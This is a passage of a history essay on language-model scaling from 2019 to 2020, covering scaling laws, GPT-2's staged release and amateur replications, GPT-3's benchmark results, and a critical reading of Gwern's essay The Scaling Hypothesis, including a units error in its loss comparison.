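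The first term depends on the model's size and the second on how long it trains. Ten times as many steps removes 83% of the second term, while a model ten times larger removes only 16% of the first. The second term therefore soon becomes small, and then only a larger model helps much. For a fixed budget, it is best to stop training when the second term is about a tenth of the first. Researchers usually trained for much longer, until the loss had almost stopped falling. By these formulas, they could reach the same loss with 65% less compute by using a model 2.7 times larger and stopping early. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that this advice called for far too little training data, but OpenAI planned GPT-3 while the advice was still accepted.

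Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the curves, and called the dependence on model size and compute especially mysterious. They also noticed that their formulas must eventually contradict each other, because efficient training uses new text so slowly that at some point the compute formula predicts a lower loss than the data formula allows. They put that point at 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, used more than a third of that compute. Kaplan and colleagues also left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, though they thought a smooth curve might hide sudden changes in ability.

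Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues at MIT had already published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* in September 2019, with a formula that predicts error from model size and data size together, for images as well as text. Rosenfeld's later *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) presents the OpenAI results as following this work and confirming part of it at a much larger scale. Kaplan and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the 2019 paper had appeared after they finished theirs. If so, OpenAI had its curves by about the middle of 2019, which agrees with Amodei's memory of first seeing the scaling that year. Kaplan and colleagues also called the Baidu paper perhaps the closest to their own, but Hestness and colleagues had found in it that data must grow faster than model size, and they found the opposite.

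OpenAI acted on the curves by giving Amodei 50 to 60% of the company's entire compute for GPT-3, according to Big Technology.

### What the researchers had read

Some of these people did read the forums or their forerunners. Amodei told Patel that around 2005 he had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's early writing online. He concluded that AI of that kind was far away, and he said the 2012 image-recognition result changed his mind. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, among others, for discussion and comments on drafts. Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time and wrote regularly for LessWrong's readers. Cotra was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with risks from AI, and later in 2020 she posted a long forecast on LessWrong that drew on OpenAI's measurements. This is clear evidence of contact, and in Cotra's case the information went from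 OpenAI to LessWrong.

The papers show little sign that rationalist writing influenced the researchers. The Baidu paper cites only technical work, and the earlier work that Kaplan and colleagues discuss is machine-learning research. Google's T5 paper does cite a web essay as background to its experiments on scale, but the essay is Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*, which came from outside the rationalist community. Citations are weak evidence of influence, though, because a researcher persuaded by a blog post will usually cite a paper that makes the same point.

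The absence of rationalist arguments is harder to explain away in private letters. When Sutskever asked Musk for more graphics cards, he wrote about the size of the Dota experiments and what a university could no longer afford. He could have used an argument from Bostrom's circle without embarrassment, because Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014.

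## GPT-2 on the forums and the first amateur copies, 2019

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, few people on the forums had looked at a scaling curve. Forum users judged the model mostly by reading its output.

GPT-2 was a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1. Its training text, described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. The researchers treated the upvotes as a sign that a person had found the page worth reading. After removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, they had about 8 million pages, or 40 gigabytes of text.

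Radford and colleagues did this because ordinary text contains many examples of people doing tasks. A news story may quote a politician in French and then give the English, and a model that can translate will predict the English better. If so, a researcher can set a task by writing the start of a document whose natural continuation is the answer. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") after a news article, because people online write that before a summary. For translation, they wrote a few pairs of sentences, then a new sentence and an equals sign. They called all of this "zero-shot", meaning without any training for the task, although OpenAI later called a prompt with worked examples "few-shot".

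The results were uneven. GPT-2 scored 55 on questions about a passage, compared with 89 for people, and equalled or beat three of four older systems that had been trained on 127,000 examples. But it often answered a "who" question with any name from the passage. Its summaries scored 21.4, against 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Removing the "TL;DR:" cue lowered the score to 15.0. Its translations from French were poor, but Radford and colleagues were surprised that it could translate at all, since they had filtered out non-English pages, leaving only 10 megabytes of French.

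The better evidence for scale came from training four sizes of the same model.

| Parameters | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Right answers on LAMBADA | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | Right answers on nouns in children's books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 35.1 | 46.0% | 37.5 | 87.7% |
| 345 million | 15.6 | 55.5% | 26.4 | 92.4% |
| 762 million | 10.9 | 60.1% | 22.1 | 93.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 8.6 | 63.2% | 17.5 | 93.3% |

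LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage when the clue lies far back in the text. From the smallest GPT-2 model to the largest, the loss on LAMBADA fell from 5.1 bits a word to 3.1. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits, so the largest model's perplexity was about 8.6, meaning it was as unsure as someone choosing among 8.6 equally likely words. Even this model did about as well on new web pages as on the ones it had trained on, and it was still improving when training stopped, which suggested that a bigger model would do better. OpenAI's public announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), also predicted improvement from more compute and data, so forum readers could get a modest version of the scaling argument from the company itself.

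### Holding the model back

OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2. It feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam, and it called the decision an experiment. It wrote that other researchers could copy the work, and that it mainly hoped to gain time for discussion. Most people on Twitter and in the press thought that withholding the full model was a publicity stunt.

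OpenAI began using the phrase "staged release" in May, when it released the 345-million-parameter version. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's first position, which seems fair, because in February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The 774-million version (the same model earlier counted as 762 million) followed in August and the full model in November.

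In the interval, OpenAI had outsiders study the model. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected GPT-2's articles. In a later survey, the three larger versions of the model scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility. OpenAI cited the small gain between the last two as a reason for releasing the full model.

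### What the forums read into the samples

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, wrote Slate Star Codex, probably the most popular blog in the rationalist community. In *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* he looked at GPT-2's answer to a homework question about the causes of the American Civil War. The answer sounds like a student essay, but its reasoning is circular, since it says the war happened because books and films tell us "that it was the cause". Alexander compared the model's writing to dreams, in which each moment follows from the last but the whole makes no sense. He joked that a brain running at 5% capacity was about as good as the best AI of 2019.

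In his next post, "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence", Alexander responded to a machine-learning researcher who had told him that GPT-2 was a brute-force pattern matcher that blended up the internet. He replied that people do this too, only they blend more finely. As evidence, he listed things GPT-2 could do without having been trained to do them, such as translating, summarising, making up acronyms and counting to five. He expected GPT-2 to fail if asked to add four thousand and eight to two thousand and six, but he thought a very similar program with a thousand times the data and computing power would succeed, because it would have found the pattern in sentences containing "plus".

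That is a brief version of the pretraining thesis, written fifteen months before Gwern's essay. Alexander had no measurements to support the step from counting to arithmetic. He relied on a theory he already favoured, that the brain is mainly a prediction machine.

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and blogger, drew nearly the opposite lesson from OpenAI's showpiece, a news story about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. In *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* she went through it line by line. The scientists name the animals "Ovid's Unicorn" after their distinctive horn, although Ovid has nothing to do with horns. A sentence later the animals have four horns, and later still unicorns may descend from humans and unicorns. A reader who skims misses these errors. Constantin concluded that GPT-2 could pass for human with people who weren't concentrating,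 and that much everyday reading and writing takes very little thought. If she was right, Alexander could not infer much from fluent prose. OpenAI had also picked the samples by hand. It reported that the model produced a reasonable sample about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones.

The LessWrong threads contained more speculation than testing. The member who started *Implications of GPT-2* hoped that a later version could play one side of a Turing test (a conversation in which a judge tries to tell machine from human). If it could, people might have it simulate a hierarchy of AI safety researchers, who would work out how to make AI safe. A sceptic replied that GPT-2 brought strong versions of the Turing test no nearer. In March another member guessed that a successor would appear in 2020 and train on 400 gigabytes of text, plus pictures. GPT-3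 did appear in 2020, and it trained mostly on 570 gigabytes of filtered web text, without pictures.

Others on LessWrong thought GPT-2 was closer to a compressed lookup table than to a program that thinks. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI had partly tested this by checking what share of the eight-word sequences in standard test texts also occurred in GPT-2's training text. The average was 3.2%, less than the 5.9% those tests shared with their own official training sets. When they dropped every LAMBADA passage with any overlap, accuracy fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. So GPT-2 wasn't looking up the answers, though it could still have been doing a shallow kind of pattern matching.

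The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in January 2020 that GPT-2 was shallow. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, published in The Gradient, he gave the model short stories to finish. When a story had six frogs on a log, two leaving and three joining, GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen. Marcus inferred that it had learned how words go together without any model of the things they describe. A few weeks earlier, on 31 December 2019, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had criticised Marcus on LessWrong. Marcus had long argued that plain networks could not master the abstract structure of language, yet GPT-2 wrote grammatical, idiomatic English. Both had a point, but they disagreed about whether more of the same training would fix errors like the frog count, and no experiment on GPT-2 could settle that.

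### Gwern's poems and a game of chess

Some forum members preferred to experiment with the small model, which was publicly available. LessWrong's staff trained it on every post and comment on the site, let it post in the discussions on 1 April, and then banned it.

In *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry* (2019), Gwern describes fine-tuning the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 117 megabytes of poetry from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new text, and it needs little data because the model can already produce English. He trained one variant on the poems as a continuous stream. For the other, he labeled each line with its source book so that the model could distinguish between the poets.

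Alexander had already tried and failed to get rhyme and metre out of the original small model. He had thought this limit was fundamental, because a program that has never heard a sound could not work out rhythm from strings of letters. Gwern's version managed both, and in *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* (2019) Alexander admitted his mistake and wrote that GPT-2 "just didn't have enough training data". Gwern's version still had trouble sustaining rhyme. Given lines by Alexander Pope, it would write one perfect couplet and then slide into gibberish.

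Gwern succeeded with a model no larger than the one Alexander had failed with. The poems are therefore evidence against an argument common among doubters, that if a model fails at something, no such model could succeed. Because the model's size had not changed, they are not evidence that bigger networks are better.

In late 2019, Alexander asked Gwern whether GPT-2 could play chess. Gwern passed the idea to Shawn Presser, a programmer he often worked with, who had a working version within a week. Presser fine-tuned GPT-2 on a large collection of games written as text, in which each move is a short string such as "e2e4". To play, a person types a move, the program adds it to the record of the game so far, and GPT-2 predicts the next string. Nobody gave GPT-2 the rules or a picture of the board, and it did not search ahead.

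GPT-2 opened sensibly, but in longer games it lost track of the position and proposed more and more illegal moves, which Presser's program had to screen out. Alexander, who says he plays once every few years, published his game in January 2020. GPT-2 lost its queen for no reason, captured one of his rooks after he blundered just as badly, and eventually lost. A chess program from the 1970s would have done better. Alexander was interested that a text predictor had learned anything about a two-dimensional board from strings of letters and digits, and he wrote that he still didn't know how impressed to be.

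Gwern was more confident. He gave an early version of the case he would make at length in *The Scaling Hypothesis* in the "What Progress?" section of his newsletter for the end of 2019, some five months before GPT-3.

### Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (Leahy, 2019), he says he had never used a transformer before and that the job took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money.

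The money paid for preparing the data and testing the code. Google provided the computing power, which was the expensive part, through a programme that lends researchers its TPUs, chips made for neural networks. When Leahy mentioned to the staff that he was running short, they usually gave him more, which surprised him. He got about a week on a machine more powerful than the one OpenAI had used. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's own training run would have cost about $43,000 at 2019 rental prices.

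OpenAI had published the design of GPT-2 but not its training code or training text. Leahy built his own dataset by scraping pages from newer Reddit links, guessed some of the settings, and used a different method for adjusting the parameters because the usual one took too much memory.

He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. In an 11,000-word essay he argued, among other things, that this technology might push people to deal better with misinformation, and he asked readers to change his mind. Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI talked with him for an hour. He came away with more respect for the company's caution, but he still planned to publish it.

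Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of MIRI, who persuaded him not to release his model, using an argument that had little to do with GPT-2 itself. Leahy explained his decision on 13 June in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, which is quoted in a LessWrong thread of the same name. He wrote that someone will eventually build a system that really is dangerous, and "there need to be commonly accepted safety norms before that happens". Researchers are under pressure to publish first, he argued, and if people ridicule or undercut anyone who delays out of caution, the next laboratory will not delay. He still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2, but he withheld the model to support safety norms.

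By then Leahy had also learned that there was little to withhold. He measured the copy properly with OpenAI's help and published the scores in his *Addendum* (2019). The table compares them with those of OpenAI's largest and smallest models. The scores are perplexities, so lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | WikiText-2 | LAMBADA | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | 1.5 billion | 18.7 | 8.6 | 36.5 |
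| GPT-2, smallest | 117 million | 29.4 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Leahy's copy | 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 109.5 | 202.3 |

Leahy's copy of GPT-2 did worse on all three tests than a model one-thirteenth its size that had been publicly available since February. He had let training and test data mix in his first evaluation, and the samples he had shown came from a model only halfway through training. "I got cold feet once I realized what I was sitting on," he wrote. He thought the faults in his setup would be easy to fix.

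He had the right number of parameters, similar text and ample hardware, but small differences in the training procedure hurt his model far more than the extra size helped it. Kaplan and colleagues, who drew their smooth curves at about this time, already knew how to train each model well.

In the thread, a commenter suspected that Leahy had changed his mind because important people were kind to him, and that withholding a broken model was a way to take part in history. The member who had started the thread replied that an hour with OpenAI, the most prestigious party involved, had not changed Leahy's mind. Leahy agreed that withholding the model was symbolic. Another commenter thought Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately before issuing a public ultimatum, but Shlegeris said he would not have contacted Leahy if Leahy had kept the matter private.

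### Two graduates at Brown

People in the thread discussed this in terms of Bostrom's "unilateralist's curse". If several people can each release something, and each decides alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If six groups have a copy and each has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all six do is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

In August 2019 OpenAI reported having talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet released a full-size model. The software company Hugging Face had decided against releasing one, and a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had made the same decision about a similar model called Grover.

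Two days after that report, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, put a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online. They had no experience with language models. They adapted Grover's published code, kept most of its settings, and got scores close to GPT-2's on most tests, so their copy worked, unlike Leahy's. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which was also a gift from Google.

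Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay made sense only if the model was hard to reproduce. They reasoned that since two beginners had reproduced it, many others could, and that a public copy would at least help researchers building detectors for machine-written text. This answers the case for keeping GPT-2 itself secret, but not Leahy's argument, which was about the habits researchers should form before a dangerous model comes along.

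Outsiders matched OpenAI's result in about six months, using hardware that one of its largest competitors lent them for free. Leahy's decision to withhold his model delayed a full-size release by at most seven weeks.

When OpenAI published the original on 5 November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) discusses in *GPT-2 five years later*. He still thought well-founded forecasts of harm eventually come true, but that people are bad at predicting when the harm will come and how severe it will be. By 2021, Leahy was releasing large models himself as a founder of EleutherAI.

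## GPT-3 and Gwern's essay, May 2020

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages, with public warnings about misuse. It announced GPT-3 on 28 May 2020 in a long technical paper, without a blog post. For the first weeks, outsiders could judge the model only by the paper's scores and samples.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and made the model bigger. GPT-3 is a transformer with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It can process up to 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,400 words) at once. The main design change is that every other layer connects each token only to nearby tokens, which saves computation.

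GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Processing each token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Multiplying these three numbers gives a little over 3 × 10²³ operations, which matches the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI reported.

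GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens of text for each parameter. OpenAI was following Kaplan and colleagues' advice to build very large models and train them briefly. A smaller version of GPT-3, with 2.7 billion parameters, took about as much compute to train as Facebook's RoBERTa-Large, which had an eighth of the parameters and trained on nearly seven times as many tokens.

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish unfiltered web text from collections they trusted, such as Wikipedia and the Reddit-selected pages used to train GPT-2. They kept mostly pages that resembled the trusted collections, which cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. They also used the trusted collections more often, so GPT-3's training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered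 web pages.

### Learning from the prompt

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. They tested each one, without changing its parameters, by giving it a prompt with worked examples of a task, usually 10 to 100, followed by a new case to complete. They called this few-shot learning, and also meta-learning, on the idea that a model picks up many skills during training and adapts them to the prompt. In a footnote, they leave open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training.

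The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two tests. LAMBADA is the last-word test that OpenAI had also used for GPT-2. Natural Questions consists of factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory.

| Parameters | LAMBADA, no examples | LAMBADA, few-shot | Natural Questions, no examples | Natural Questions, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
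| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 57.0 | 4.4 | 9.7 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 78.1 | 6.0 | 13.2 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 | 81.3 | 7.8 | 21.0 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 86.4 | 14.6 | 29.9 |

Examples in the prompt made the smallest model much worse on LAMBADA and the largest much better. The passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence. The examples show this, but only the larger models could use them. GPT-3 still did worse on Natural Questions than Google's much smaller T5, which scored 34.5 after training on questions of that kind.

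Arithmetic improved much more suddenly. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit additions and subtractions right about half the time and everything else less than a tenth of the time. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, along with 80% of three-digit, about a quarter of four-digit and about a tenth of five-digit additions. Scott Alexander had guessed that a thousand times GPT-2's data and computing power would be enough for four-digit addition. GPT-3 achieved its partial success at four digits with something like a hundred times GPT-2's computing power.

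GPT-3's results on other tests were uneven. It solved 65% of a set of analogy questions from the American college entrance exam, on which the average applicant had scored 57%. People could tell its short news articles from real ones only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But it could not spell a word backwards, and did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On SuperGLUE, the set of reading tests on which T5 had come close to human scores, GPT-3 got 71.8 while the best fine-tuned system got 89.0.

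Some test questions were in the training text. The researchers had tried to remove them, but a bug in their filter left many in, and retraining would have cost too much. They rescored the tests using only questions with no overlap, and most results hardly changed.

Brown and colleagues did not endorse the strong scaling hypothesis in OpenAI's paper. They rejected a recent argument that more hardware and data were "not the path forward", citing the gains on LAMBADA. But they expected that scaling up pure prediction would probably reach a limit and that it would need to be combined with another method, such as reinforcement learning, learning goals from people, or adding images. One reason was that training treats every token as equally important, although some matter far more than others.

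### "A disappointing paper"

According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, researchers showed remarkably little interest in GPT-3 at first, and much of what they said was dismissive. One of the more careful critics was nostalgebraist, a blogger who admired GPT-2 and had defended it against Gary Marcus a few months earlier. Within days of GPT-3's announcement, nostalgebraist (2020) published *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* on LessWrong.

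His main complaint was that GPT-3 was only a bigger GPT-2. GPT-2 had shown that very large transformers do surprising things, which few people knew at the time. By 2020 this was common knowledge in the field, and several companies had built larger models that deserved the name "GPT-3" just as much. He also thought OpenAI cared too much about test scores. GPT-2 had impressed him because it could do the tests at all without preparation, whereas with GPT-3 OpenAI was aiming for high scores, and the model often scored below smaller models with fine-tuning.

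He was equally doubtful about few-shot learning. In one chart of SuperGLUE results, he saw performance improve with the first example and then stay nearly flat. For arithmetic, the researchers had put 50 solved problems in the prompt, and he asked what the model could learn from the fiftieth that it had not learned from the forty-ninth. A model that can already add needs only an example or two to identify the task. A model that could work out the rules of an unfamiliar system from the examples would have a general ability to reason, which he called "wild" for a language model. The researchers had not tested for this ability. He later suggested a test with fake arithmetic, in which the symbols have non-standard meanings.

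The experiment that interested nostalgebraist most was a minor part of the paper. The researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and had it use them in sentences. When told that to "farduddle" is to jump up and down very fast, it wrote about a little sister who got excited and started doing "crazy farduddles". Developmental linguists give children tests like this, which had been hard for earlier language models. But the researchers showed only a handful of cases and never measured a success rate.

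Daniel Kokotajlo and others answered that OpenAI had now confirmed a prediction it made with GPT-2, and that this was news even if people had expected it. One commenter reported going from 60% to 90% confidence that language models would keep scaling, and from about 20% to 30% that some form of transformative AI was less than five years away.

Another commenter, dxu, listed tests on which scores had stayed flat across the smaller models and then jumped with GPT-3, and argued that the remaining failures might disappear in the same way. Nostalgebraist thought the same graphs showed mostly noise, and he was probably right about some of them. One test on dxu's list, CB, had only 56 questions, so three lucky answers would raise a score by more than five points. But the arithmetic tests had 2,000 problems each, and a jump from under 10% to 80% on that many problems is too large to be noise.

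In a later review of his post, nostalgebraist stood by most of the criticism but withdrew the claim that the GPT-3 paper was about the least interesting transformer paper one could imagine in 2020. He also admitted that he hadn't realised OpenAI was serious about prompting as a practical way to use a model, and that he was surprised when the company decided to sell access to GPT-3 on that basis. By November 2021, when he published *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), he thought nearly everyone was either too impressed by scaling or not impressed enough.

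### From newsletter to essay

Gwern's response first appeared in a monthly newsletter, *May 2020 News* (Gwern, 2020), which listed "GPT-3 scaling, implications, deep theory", news about computer-generated anime pictures, and one book review. The newsletter was out by 3 June, when a LessWrong reader linked to it in a diary.

In July, Gwern wrote a long comment on LessWrong about why Google and DeepMind had not built anything like GPT-3. He later combined the two texts into the essay and kept editing it for years. Anyone who quotes the current version as a prediction from May 2020 may be quoting something he wrote later. Several passages contain clues to when he wrote them.

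| Date | Passage |
|---|---|
| May or early June 2020 | the newsletter's commentary on GPT-3 |
| July 2020 | most of the passage on rival laboratories |
| July 2020 or later | the summary at the top, which mentions public access to GPT-3 |
| About the end of August 2020 | a challenge to name a comparable model as large as Microsoft's Turing-NLG |
| 26 October 2020 | a note that nobody had yet built a larger one, apart from GPT-3 |
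| December 2020 | a footnote saying that almost no researcher would predict what larger models could do |
| 2022 or later | an appendix on whether text predictors become agents |
| 19 October 2025 | "Roughly, yes", in answer to whether GPT-3 would start an arms race |

The name "weak scaling hypothesis" also seems to be an addition. The July comment describes DeepMind's outlook in almost the same words as the essay, but it doesn't include the name or the phrases from Shane Legg's 2009 post.

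### The case for scale

Gwern begins with the scaling curves. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss kept falling as a power law for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the range Kaplan and colleagues had tested. Gwern had thought the big models of 2019 and early 2020 showed the curves starting to flatten, and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, "and the scaling curves still are not bending!" This premise is based on measurement, though Gwern states it a little more strongly than Brown and colleagues, who wrote that one could perhaps detect a slight bend.

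He then argues that size brought new abilities that nobody had designed. He calls this the "blessings of scale" and collects examples from across machine learning. In one, programs trained on a few hundred levels of a video game mastered those levels and got worse at others, but programs trained on thousands of levels began to handle new ones.

The eight GPT-3 models provide good evidence of this because they had the same training text and differed mainly in size. The comparison with GPT-2 is weaker evidence because OpenAI had also changed the training text. Gwern also relied heavily on GPT-3's jokes, poems and other samples, and he conceded that the standard test scores gave no reason to expect them. He saw this as a fault in the tests. A commenter under nostalgebraist's post later gave him some support, reporting that a better prompt had closed half the gap on the word-meaning test where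 GPT-3 had scored at chance. Still, part of this premise rests on one experienced user's impressions.

Gwern explains why size should have this effect by picturing a large network as containing a huge number of smaller ones. Some memorise pieces of text, and others carry out a general procedure. Memorising is easier at first, so the memorising networks dominate when there is little data or training. As the data grows, they need more space, while a general procedure stays the same size. Eventually the simplest way to predict all the sums on the internet is to do addition. With enough different tasks, he argues, the simplest solution is a general method for learning tasks, which is how he explains few-shot learning.

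This is a conjecture. He gave no measurements of the smaller networks inside GPT-3, and his citation for the sudden switch from memorising to calculating dates from 2021.

GPT-3's arithmetic scores test this idea to some extent. Gwern guesses that a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for the rule of addition. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so GPT-3 could have got its perfect two-digit score from a stored table. But there are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000, and when Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit test additions, they found only 17. The wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, so memory alone can't easily explain GPT-3's 80% score on three-digit addition.

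But the accuracy of a program that had fully learned the rule would not fall to 25% when the numbers got one digit longer. Gwern blames the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens, and reports that writing them with commas markedly improved five-digit addition. That makes his explanation more plausible, but GPT-3 may also have learned some general steps and memorised the rest.

### Janelle and the last fraction of a bit

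The essay's deepest argument is for the pretraining thesis, that a model can't predict text as well as people do without their knowledge and reasoning. Gwern describes training as a series of lessons in which the model learns letter frequencies, then spelling, then which words occur together, then grammar. Each lesson is harder than the one before, applies to less of the text, and lowers the loss by less.

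His example of a late lesson is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." Suppose one model knows nothing about names and gives "he" and "she" a probability of one half each. Its loss on that choice is

$$-\log_2 \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

A second model has learned that Janelle is usually a woman's name and gives "she" a probability close to 1, so its loss on that word is close to 0. The sentence has 73 characters, counting spaces, so the second model's advantage is 1/73, or about 0.014, bits per character. This agrees with Gwern's figure of just under 0.02. Any reader would notice the wrong pronoun at once, but it barely changes the average loss. Over a whole book the effect would be smaller still, since most sentences contain no such choice.

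Gwern argues that as a model's loss approaches the human level, the remaining errors are mostly hard ones. To avoid them, the model must keep track of who is dead, know that ice cream in a freezer won't melt, and follow a dozen scheming guests at a dinner party. A small improvement in average loss could then mean a large improvement in reasoning. He compares this to human life, where nearly everyone can pick up a mug of tea, and people differ in a few rare decisions that may put them in prison.

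The figures are illustrations. In a footnote, Gwern explains that he based them on watching small networks that predict one character at a time, because GPT-3's tokens don't correspond to anything intuitive. He had not measured how much of GPT-3's remaining loss came from failures of reasoning and how much came from details such as surnames and football scores.

Gwern himself gave reasons to doubt the thesis. He called it "logically impeccable" but said it had never convinced him and felt like a magic trick. Computer scientists know many methods that would solve every problem in theory but need a computer larger than the universe, and text prediction might have been another. The models might have been far too small to get past surface patterns. They might have kept absorbing facts without learning to reason, or needed a different architecture for abstract thought. The small text-predicting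 networks he had played with were fun but had not changed the field.

Gwern changed his mind because the experiment had gone well so far, not because GPT-3 had exposed a logical error in any of these doubts. That success was a reasonable basis for expecting the next experiment to go well too, but it didn't show where progress would stop. He admitted that he knew of nobody who had predicted in numbers that these abilities would appear at this size, and when he asked what a larger model would learn, he answered, "I don't know."

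### Bits, nats and a thousand times the compute

To estimate how far scaling might go, Gwern used the curve that Brown and colleagues had fitted to their models:

$$L(C) = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

*C* is the compute in petaflop/s-days. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3's 3,640 and, as in the essay, 1.24 for a thousand times as much, which is about 28% lower. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier formula gives 1.76 for GPT-3, which is close given that the training text had changed.

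The mistake is in the comparison with GPT-2. Gwern gives GPT-2's loss as about 3.3 and says that GPT-3 halved it. He got 3.3 by reading a perplexity of about 10 off a chart and taking the logarithm to base 2, so his figure is in bits. The formula for GPT-3 appears to be in nats, the unit Kaplan and colleagues had used, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. In nats, a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.30. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for predicting loss from model size also gives 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is good evidence that Gwern compared bits with nats.

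| Comparison | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the essay has it | 3.32 bits | 1.73 nats | 48% |
| Both in nats | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Both in bits | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |
| LAMBADA, in bits | 3.11 | 1.58 | 49% |
| Penn Treebank, in bits | 5.16 | 4.36 | 16% |

Even the corrected figure of 25% compares losses on different texts, because OpenAI measured each model on text like its own training data. The last two rows avoid this problem because OpenAI ran both models on the same tests, and the losses follow from the perplexities it published. The loss did halve on LAMBADA, where the clue to the missing word lies far back in the passage, but fell by only a sixth on Penn Treebank, a collection of older text. That difference fits Gwern's idea that later progress comes from the harder, long-range cases, though two tests are limited evidence.

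Correcting the units helps Gwern's argument. He asked what a model might gain from cutting the loss by another 30%, if GPT-3 had gained so much from cutting it by 50%. In consistent units, GPT-3's abilities came with a fall of 0.57 nats, and a thousand times more compute would bring another 0.49. The next fall would be nearly as large as the last, instead of less than a third of its size. It would also need a much larger increase in compute, since GPT-3 had used only about a hundred times as much as GPT-2.

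In a footnote, Gwern estimates the compute needed for a model to predict text as well as a person. He guesses from scattered test results that GPT-3's loss was about twice a person's, which would put the human level at 0.86. By the formula, reaching that level would take 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. He calls this extrapolation irresponsible, and the result depends heavily on his guess. If the human level were 1.0, the multiple would fall to about 95,000, and if it were 0.75, the multiple would rise to about 38 million.

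The footnote is also hard to reconcile with the main text, where Gwern puts the human level at about 0.7 bits per character. A GPT-3 token is about 0.7 of a word, or roughly four characters, so a loss of 2.5 bits per token is a little over 0.6 bits per character. By this measure, GPT-3 should already have understood everything a person does, and it plainly didn't. The two figures most likely come from different texts, since web pages are full of repeated phrases that are easy to predict. Until someone tests people and models on the same passages, the pretraining thesis has no definite loss at which a model should reach human-level understanding.

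### Why rivals would not follow

Gwern estimated that GPT-3's compute had cost about $5 million. He thought a model with trillions of parameters might cost between $10 million and $100 million, which is a lot for a university but little for a government or a large company. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had already used half as much compute as GPT-3. He therefore saw a hardware overhang, meaning that the computers and money for much stronger AI already existed but nobody was using them for it.

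Gwern exaggerated when he added that the world could have built GPT-3 "decades ago". By Moravec's figures, the largest supercomputers of 1998 could do about a trillion operations a second. At that speed, one of them would have needed about 10,000 years to train GPT-3.

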